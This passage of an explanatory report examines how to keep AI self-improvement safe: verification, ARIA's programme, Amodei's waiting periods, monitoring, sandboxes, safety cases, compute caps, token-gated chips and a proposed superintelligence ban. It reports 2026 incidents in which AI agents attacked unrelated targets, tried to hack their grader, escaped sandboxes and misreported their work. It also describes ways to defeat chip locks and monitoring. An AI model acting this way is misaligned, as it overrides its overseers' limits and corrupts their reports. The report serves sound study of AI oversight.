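The network in the tank story could pass one of these tests and still be classifying photos by the weather. The verifier might prove that changing every pixel of a photo by one brightness step never changes the network's answer. That proof would show that the answer is stable near that photo, but not that it is right or that the network based it on the relevant features of the photo.

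The problems in the competition that come closest to testing a chatbot have the same limitation. They concern a classifier that recognises when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, since chatbots may have to say that they aren't. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier has to show that every list within a certain range gets the right label. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. A paraphrase outside the range could also get the wrong label, and the chatbot could answer dishonestly even if the classifier recognises the question.

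To prove that a network has safe goals, someone would first have to express "safe goals" as a condition on its inputs and outputs. For an agent, that condition would have to cover long sequences of actions and their consequences, so stating it would also require a model of the world.

Verifiers can prove that a controller keeps a very simple simulated machine safe. In one set of problems, a second network marks certain states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state respects the safety limits, and that the machine never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. By induction, a machine that starts in a marked state then stays safe forever. The guarantee covers every state in a bounded region, not just those near a few examples. But the machines have only two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

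Each round of training changes a self-improving system's weights, so the verifier must run again unless the new weights are close enough to the old ones for a method like Scrivens's distance check to apply.

### Moving the knowledge into code

Tegmark would rather not verify powerful networks at all. Under his plan, developers would use the networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, then have the networks write what they had learned as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification. Developers would deploy this code instead of the networks.

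Tegmark's example is a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discovered one, people would ask him to write a program and then verify it, rather than have him steer the rocket himself. In the talk, Tegmark also said that his collaborators were verifying a real product, the messaging app Signal.

He accepts that extraction has limits, since cats can't write down what they know and people can write down only a modest fraction of what they know. But he conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that a system close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its knowledge into code.

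The vericoding results don't test this conjecture. They show that language models can write short programs that meet a given specification, but the task didn't involve extracting a skill from a network's weights or showing that the resulting code was as good as the network.

Some skills, such as docking a spacecraft, should transfer well, because the task has a fairly clear specification and engineers have good models of how spacecraft move. General competence is more doubtful. Suppose a neural network has become good at noticing when a scientific report is misleading. It might write down some rules, such as checking whether the numbers add up, but these may capture only a small part of its skill. Even if it could write a complete program, people would need a formal definition of "misleading" before they could verify that the program works. They could still prove other useful things about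 the program, such as that it never sends data over a computer network, but they would have little assurance that its judgements were right.

The conjecture could also be true without solving the problem. For example, one system might know 100 things and be able to export 10% of them, while a more intelligent one knows 10,000 and can export half. The exportable fraction is five times larger, but the knowledge left in the network has grown from 90 things to 5,000. A developer who deployed the network itself would have access to all 10,000, and the temptation to do so grows with the usefulness of the knowledge that can't be exported.

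AI research is the most important skill for takeoff. Parts of it, such as writing a faster routine for multiplying matrices, have exact specifications, but deciding which experiment to run next doesn't. If the neural network still makes those decisions, it has to keep running while it designs its successor, even if the company releases only verified code to the public. Tegmark's plan could make the products of such a system much safer, but the company would still need another way to control the system itself.

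### A British programme changes course

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is funding the most direct attempt to put the three-part framework into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that would verify the AI's proposed actions.

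In late 2025 the programme cancelled its machine-learning track and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that the agency would probably not choose any of the applicants.

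ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, now the director, published a revised plan in May 2026. It says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also says its earlier assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available has proved wrong.

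The tools track was fully funded by May. A call for proposals on security-critical software closed on 1 July and also invited teams to attack the verified systems. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

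ARIA changed its plan before trying to build a gatekeeper for advanced AI, so the change doesn't show that one is impossible. It shows how hard it is for a programme of a few years to keep pace with AI development. The new aim of verifying infrastructure is more achievable, but verifying infrastructure doesn't certify a self-improving system. Ammann also lists as an open question whether developers will still be able to steer the leading models through 2030. The programme needs those models to do much of its work, though it doesn't need to trust them blindly.

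### The record so far

The four objects that a proof might cover are at very different stages:

| Object of proof | What people have achieved | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Complete proofs for a kernel and a compiler; AI agents that solve many small tasks and 27 of the 43 projects in *Vero* | Reliable proofs for large new systems, and assurance that specifications and interfaces are right |
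| Learned weights | Proofs that outputs stay within limits for small changes of input, or for all states of very simple controllers | Any comparable proof for a leading language model, and a formal statement of what safe goals are |
| A successor's reasoning | Theorems about idealised agents, and compilers that carry a proof through self-compilation | A proof that a learned system's judgement about its own successors is sound |
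| Effects on the world | Guarantees within models of simple, well-understood systems | A trustworthy model of people, biology or AI research that covers everything a more capable successor might do |

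## Slowing, watching and staging self-improvement

Nobody can yet prove that a leading AI system is safe, but companies already use such systems to help build their successors. Many people at those companies hope instead to manage the danger by keeping each step of self-improvement small, watching it closely and making sure they can undo it.

### The case for small steps

The argument for proof depended mostly on the premise that people can't correct a system once it is far ahead of them. The same premise also supports keeping the system from getting far ahead until people are ready. In the earlier example of a thousand changes, overseers made success very likely without proving anything, but only as long as they caught 99% of the errors. They have a reasonable chance of keeping that up if each successor is only slightly more capable than the last and people study each one before building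 the next.

This approach has some advantages over proof. It works on learned weights of any size. It tests the real system, so an error in a world model can't invalidate the result. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to specify. For example, someone reading the system's new instructions might have noticed the instruction to bypass certificate checks.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Each is much less useful without the others. A developer that can't measure the risk doesn't know when to stop. Even if it can, it may not stop if it has promised investors a new model by a set date.

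This policy is now called "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes it from a pause. Under pacing, people choose how fast AI develops and slow it down when security or institutions can't keep up. Leicht complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice.

### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the more specific proposals and gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI's growing ability to build better AI was speeding up progress, which METR's measurements at Anthropic later seemed to confirm. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

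He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

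On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. Parekh's *AI* (2026) and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, give the details:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
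3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A significantly more capable model has to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before it may help improve future models. A qualified agency can lengthen the wait substantially.
5. A model that passes certain capability thresholds can't go on to further training or deployment without matching gains in safety and security.

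Most of these rules apply inside the company, which is important for takeoff. A law that covered only releases would do little to slow self-improvement, because a model can work on its successor for months before any customer sees it.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun some of this, in what Amodei calls experiments. It will wait 14 days, rather than 60, before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, is moving over 100 more, and has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse.

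### Ten generations with a wait

The 600-day example shows what a waiting period does. Each generation takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and the first ten take about 583 days. Adding a wait to each generation, and assuming that research stops during the wait, gives:

- 583 + 10 × 14 = 723 days;
- 583 + 10 × 60 = 1,183 days;
- 583 + 10 × 90 = 1,483 days.

A fixed wait matters most when the loop is fastest. A 60-day wait lengthens the first generation by a third, from 180 days to 240, but makes the tenth about nine times as long, from 7 days to 67. Even the 14-day wait triples the tenth.

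Any fixed wait between generations also removes the infinity at day 600. With a 14-day wait, a hundred generations take at least 1,400 days.

The length of the wait also affects whether anyone can finish checking a model before it starts work on its successor. If a check takes 60 days and the wait is only 14, the model will have worked on its successor for 46 days by the time the check ends. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

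### When the older models keep working

Research wouldn't actually stop during the wait. The rule would bind only the new model, so the company could carry on with the best one that had finished its own wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason why waits achieve less than they seem to. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

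It is easy to add this to the example. Assume that each generation takes the same amount of work and that each model works 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast as the one before. During the first 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 42 days, so the wait costs only 18 days. Later on several models may be waiting at once, which means that the one doing the research is two or three generations old. Repeating the calculation for all ten generations gives these totals:

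| Wait | Total if research stops | Total if older models carry on | Delay in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 583 days | 583 days | – |
| 14 days | 723 days | 620 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 1,183 days | 717 days | 134 days |
| 90 days | 1,483 days | 770 days | 187 days |
| 180 days | 2,383 days | 900 days | 317 days |

The wait also no longer sets a minimum time between models. With a 60-day wait, the sixth model arrives 43 days after the fifth, and the tenth only 18 days after the ninth. There still can't be infinitely many generations in a finite time, because in any 60-day period only models that existed at the start can do research, and they can build only finitely many successors. A 60-day check can also still finish before its model does any research. But by the tenth generation three models are waiting, so there must be enough checkers to examine all three at once.

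Gould and Bostock used a far more detailed model of takeoff from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The close match with the table is partly luck, since the two calculations rest on different assumptions. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks respectively. His estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent support, and he stresses that they are very uncertain.

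These figures are all well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In the example, even a six-month wait gains slightly less than a year.

Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", but it more closely resembles the delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction in Yudkowsky's example. It delays the newest model's contribution, so it slows the loop greatly only if the loop can't keep accelerating without that contribution.

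### Caps on computing power

A cap on computing power limits existing models as well as new ones. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026 or to zero.

How much this slows research depends on how well AI researchers can compensate for having fewer chips. The earlier ceilings on research output, 2 for a ρ of −1 and 32 for a ρ of −0.2, are proportional to computing power. If the cap cuts computing power to 10%, they fall to 0.2 and 3.2 times the output before the cap. Research would then run at a fifth of its old rate at most if ρ is −1, but could run about three times as fast as before if ρ is −0.2, and nobody knows which value is nearer the truth. More efficient algorithms would also let the remaining chips do more, so regulators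 would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect.

A mild cap probably does very little. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its chips falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step. The article offers this to reassure companies worried about losing their lead, but it is also a reason to doubt that halving anything would slow progress enough. The article also notes that withholding finished models from the public doesn't slow capability growth at all.

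### Watching from the inside

Requiring risk assessments before training or internal use makes a company state what it expects a model to be able to do while the company can still decide not to proceed. The weakness is that the company writes the assessments itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the requirement but can't see how to specify a report that a company would find hard to game.

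Embedded evaluators are meant to help with this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's first essay proposes giving outsiders access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and letting them publish their findings with limited restrictions. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could also check promises that nobody else can. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original date of Anthropic's delayed pretraining run and won't see the new one. Tech Trenches does believe that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

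thezvi finds that companies have so far given evaluators less than the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Even an evaluator who sees everything may have to ask the public to take a warning on trust, if the company redacts the evidence as Anthropic did with METR's.

Monitoring covers the time between assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its step-by-step reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves such plans out. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and a capable enough system may defeat it altogether.

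Monitoring is only useful if somebody can act on what it finds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. That is quick, but it doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem, which could be much longer.

### Stages, and the way back

Staged deployment limits the harm a mistake can do by giving a system more access only as evidence about it accumulates. OpenAI first studies models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach, then lets employees use them for practical work, and finally releases them to the public. A model has to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring early on, when it knows least about a model's alignment, but has to rely more on that alignment once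 the model has wider access.

OpenAI combines several layers of protection, so that one can fail without causing harm. If three layers each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But the failures may have a common cause, such as an incorrect network diagram used by the designers of every layer. Then all three could fail together close to one time in ten.

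The second stage matters most for self-improvement, because a model that helps employees write training code is already helping to build its successor, before any review for public release. Amodei's fourth principle in effect adds a stage between finishing a model and letting it do capability research.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one turns out badly. It is one of the main attractions of improving software in small steps, since a company can store a copy before each change. The copy has to include everything that changes, because a company that restored old weights but kept the new library of skills and instructions might also keep the fault.

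Rolling an AI system back to an earlier version doesn't undo everything the later version did. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that breaks an object, which restoring the robot's software doesn't repair. If a software agent sends private data to a stranger, the stranger still has it after the rollback. A discovery about how to train better models is also hard to take back, because the researchers will remember it.

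Stages and rollback are therefore complementary. A rollback can undo less once a system can reach more, so it makes sense to find faults while the system can reach very little.

### What happened in 2026

Incidents this year give some evidence about how well these methods work. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei reports that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He also reports that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

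In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects this pause with an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. OpenAI paused again in September. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI also dropped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and which went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

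Critics can fairly say that this shows containment failing more than once. The September agent escaped after the company had received a serious warning. Learning from each failure is acceptable only while the failures are small enough to survive, and Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as the July one, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

The reply is that staging is meant to find faults early. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released to the public because internal tests showed that it was worse than the previous model. OpenAI hopes to go back to the same base model and train it differently. This was a successful review followed by something like a rollback. The July attack fits this defence much less well, because the agents affected another company before anyone stopped them.

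Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence for the critics than it may appear. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. Outsiders can't confirm this, but they have no good reason to count the delay as another containment failure.

OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. Verification could also help here. "No message from this cluster reaches the internet" is a precise specification, much closer to the seL4 kernel's integrity property than to "do not harm humanity". The proof would still depend on an accurate model of the network, and a gap like the one in September might lie in that model.

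The pauses ended, and by early December thezvi's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

### Is fourteen days worth anything?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's waiting period almost worthless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, the company will no longer be able to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate,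 and that the driver should stop.

He says his estimate of an 84-day delay is generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. In the example where older models keep working, six generations with a 14-day wait each finish only 21 days later than they would without waits.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step and has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland, who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, still calls the wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones. He is less impressed by the pretraining delay. His modelling suggests that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

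A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its competitors. Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström rejects this argument because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Häggström is right about the length of the delay. Two weeks is too short to check a frontier model thoroughly and gains little time overall. Practising a rule before it matters is useful only if the wait gets longer as the time between model generations shrinks, which Anthropic has not firmly promised. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects to the longer waits as well. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

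### Time without a method

A longer wait doesn't help if nobody knows how to use the time. Westover argues that people currently don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is true, a company that waits 90 days may learn little in that time. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

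Amodei accepts part of this, since he says pacing would be pointless unless the time is used well. According to NDTV Profit, his priorities are fixing weaknesses in the monitoring, sandboxes and training environments, continuing alignment research, improving tests, and advancing interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The fixes are the easiest to measure. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. That number doesn't show how many are left, or whether the next model has the goals its developers intend.

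A better answer is that the waiting rule lets the company use its new model for safety and security work, but not for capabilities work, so safety research has better tools than capabilities research throughout the wait. This could be a larger benefit than the delay. But it depends on the company separating the two kinds of work honestly, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. The distinction is not always obvious. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model better at building its successor.

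The objection therefore refutes the claim that waiting makes takeoff safe. But it doesn't justify removing waits, because any method of checking takes time, and finding a proof may take longer than testing.

### Where to set the thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle links the pace to evidence, to avoid arbitrary dates. When a model passes a capability threshold, its developer must show that safety has kept up before going further. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar proposal on the same day. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

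They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which are too important to leave out of a rule about self-improvement.

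Westover thinks thresholds make people slow down too late. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge is close to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He adds that as a company gets close to building a model too dangerous to use, someone could steal the model or the method for making it, so deployment isn't the only danger. He would prefer a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of risk, such as a six-month wait or a cap on computing power.

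There is a good argument for using both a fixed wait or cap and a risk threshold. The wait or cap still works when the risk assessment is wrong, and the threshold can stop a model that is still unsafe after the full wait.

### An argument with room for proofs and tests

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes safety cases, which it defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and which other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI believes developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

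The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines. Developers should clean their training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, and have models attack the sandboxes to find gaps. They should keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

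A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. For the claim that a training run won't cause serious harm outside the company, part of it might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the cluster can reach the internet | A proof about the network's configuration, and an inspection of the cables | A connection that the formal model omits |
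| If a model does get out, the monitor catches it and stops it quickly | Drills with simulated escapes | A real escape that doesn't resemble the drills |
| The model can't do serious harm before it stops | Tests of its abilities | Tests that underestimate the model |

Serious harm requires all three claims to fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof leaves out a connection, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is at most 0.5%. But if the monitor watches only the connections in the formal model, it will miss any escape through the omitted one, and the chance could be as high as 5%. A team that tries to break out can test for this weakness because it doesn't have to rely on the network diagram. If the team succeeds, the engineers know that an assumption behind their proof was false.

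Westover expects real safety cases to be much worse than this. He thinks they will be complicated, experts will disagree about them, and companies will be under great pressure to continue. He predicts that these safety cases will let dangerous development go on "with a stamp of approval". The third row is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because it depends on judging what a model could do, which gets harder as models improve. The first row is much less vulnerable. Writing out the claims separately at least prevents a company from using a sound proof about its network as evidence that its model is harmless.

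Each successor would need a new case, but part of the old one could be reused. The proof about the network doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds as long as the cluster stays the same. Tests of the model's abilities have to be repeated for each new model. If those tests take two weeks and a generation takes seven days, as the tenth one does in the example, each model will already have a successor by the time its results are ready. A 14-day wait would give the testers just enough time to finish before the model starts work on the next one.

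## Holding every developer to the same rule

A company that waits 14 days before using a new model, or two years for a proof about it, gives its rivals that long to catch up. If the first system to take off gains a decisive lead, a careful developer that is alone in following either rule may lose that lead to a careless one. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed its next model and paused general releases. By then, Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

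### What a lead can pay for

Freedom Bunker also gives Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and both would follow the 600-day path of the earlier example. Before starting, the leader spends two years proving its system safe. (A team of five or six would need about that long for the 11 person-years of work specific to the seL4 kernel.) The rival starts on day 90 and finishes on day 690, 40 days before the proof is ready.

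Short waits are much cheaper. Even if all research stops during a wait, a 90-day lead pays for six waits of 14 days, or for one of 60. It pays for more if older models carry on with the research. The table assumes that they do, and that the rival never waits. It shows where the leader stands when it finishes its tenth generation:

| What the leader does alone | Days it costs | With a 3-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
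|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 14 days per generation | 37 | 53 days ahead | 233 days ahead |
| Waits 60 days | 134 | 44 days behind | 136 days ahead |
| Waits 90 days | 187 | 97 days behind | 83 days ahead |
| Waits 180 days | 317 | 227 days behind | 47 days behind |
| Spends two years on a proof first | 730 | 640 days behind | 460 days behind |

With a three-month lead and 60-day waits, the leader stays in front for six generations, but the rival finishes the seventh first.

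A day's delay also matters more late in the series. If nobody waits, a rival that is 90 days behind trails by only half a generation when the leader finishes its first, but by just over five when the leader finishes its tenth. The temptation to skip a check is therefore greatest near the end, when overseers have the most trouble keeping up. If the rival can steal the leader's model, the leader has no lead to use for checks.

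### When the rule binds rivals too

If both companies have to spend two years on a proof, the leader is still 90 days ahead at the end. People wait longer for whatever good the technology would do, but the delay no longer changes who wins.

If a law binds only American companies, the right-hand column applies, because the nearest unbound rival is nine months behind. That lead is enough for ten waits of 90 days, but not for ten of 180 or for a two-year proof. With a lead of six months, the bottom of Amodei's range, the delay from ten 90-day waits would slightly exceed the lead. So one country could probably impose a moderate throttle by itself without losing its lead. A proof requirement would need China's agreement, unless proofs came to take weeks instead of years.

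Companies can't easily make such a deal among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei wants governments to consider limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also says that any agreement with an authoritarian government must address the risk of that government secretly breaking the rules.

That risk grows with the strictness of the rule. In the example, a developer that secretly ignores a 60-day wait gains 134 days over ten generations, while one that skips a two-year proof gains 730 days. Inspectors could easily check a submitted proof, but they would still have to find the projects that never submitted one.

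### Chips that refuse

Tegmark and Omohundro would rather use hardware that physically can't break the rule than rely on inspectors or courts. Their plan has three parts.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed the idea in the 1990s for modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. AI can now write such code and proofs for many small tasks. But nobody can prove that the learned weights of today's leading models are safe, so a chip that required such a proof would run none of them.

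Provably compliant hardware is hardware proven to obey its specification, such as a chip that refuses to run any program without an acceptable proof. Checking proofs needn't slow the chip much, because the operating system can remember which programs have passed and check each one only once. It is harder to protect the chip from its own owner, who can work on it in a laboratory. Like the DNA synthesiser, the chip has to detect tampering and erase its keys in response. Detection requires sensors for temperature, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, among others.

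Tegmark and Omohundro cite two existing steps in this direction, Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which keep keys and data in a protected part of the processor. Neither requires a proof of safety before running a program. Intel's version has also failed at the easier task of keeping keys secret. In 2018 researchers published an attack called Foreshadow, which extracted the keys that a machine uses to show outsiders that it is running genuine protected code. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and chips that people can inspect for hidden flaws as unsolved problems.

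Provable contracts are the part of the proposal that would hold rival developers to the same rules. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that makes a payment automatically when agreed conditions hold. A provable contract applies the same idea to physical actions. Secure hardware checks the conditions before a drone flies or a chip computes. A "meta-contract" sets the procedure, such as a vote, for changing other contracts.

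One application is a chip that stops unless it receives a steady supply of digital tokens. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If each token lasts an hour, cutting off the supply would stop every chip within an hour. The regulator could also cap computing power at 10% by issuing a tenth of the tokens.

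This works without any proof about the AI model, so the same hardware could enforce a slower pace long before anyone can meet a demand for proof. That makes tokens the most useful part of the plan for a takeoff that may come soon.

The paper claims that networks of such contracts could completely eliminate social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if they cooperated. That is plausible for parties whose chips already obey the contract. But deciding whether to buy such chips is also a social dilemma, and a developer that expects its rivals not to buy them has a good reason not to buy them either.

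### What a determined state could do

The simplest way to evade the rule is to keep using old chips. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every new chip complies from now on. The old, unlocked chips make up half the total after one year and an eighth after three. But they can still support as much research as they could on the day the rule began, and more if algorithms improve.

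A state with its own chip factories can also make chips that omit the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the controls to factories and their supply chains, so that no factory could sell an unlocked chip. But someone would have to install those controls in the state's own factories.

Another option is to attack the locks. The paper accepts that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, and aims to leave the attacker with a dead chip instead of a useful one. A company might give up after ruining a few. A government can ruin thousands while it learns how to open one, and if the chips share a design, the method may work on all of them. A government could also sabotage the design before manufacture. The paper mentions a demonstration in which a hidden capacitor on a chip gains a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens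 a backdoor.

Finally, the state may refuse to let foreigners control its supply of tokens. If an American agency issued them, the US government could switch off Chinese AI, and if every token needed both countries' signatures, each country could switch off the other's AI.

The plan could therefore work fairly well against companies, criminals and states that import all their chips. Between the United States and China, it would need a treaty that puts inspectors in factories and data centres. The chips would make the inspectors' work easier, but inspectors would still be needed.

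### A ban in Congress

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to the sponsors' summary, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, and he told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

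A proof of safety wouldn't lift this demand for a stop, since the summary makes no exception for a superintelligence that has been proved safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called instead for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. A convincing proof might help produce that consensus, though the statement doesn't require a proof.

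Under the bill, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the banned level. This could make the definition hard to apply, because inspectors would have to judge what a model might do after more training or with better tools, as well as what it does today.

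Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Amodei opposes a stop partly because of the race to build AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The bill's sponsors address other countries through export controls and international agreements, but an American law can only make those a goal.

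### An accord without a speed limit

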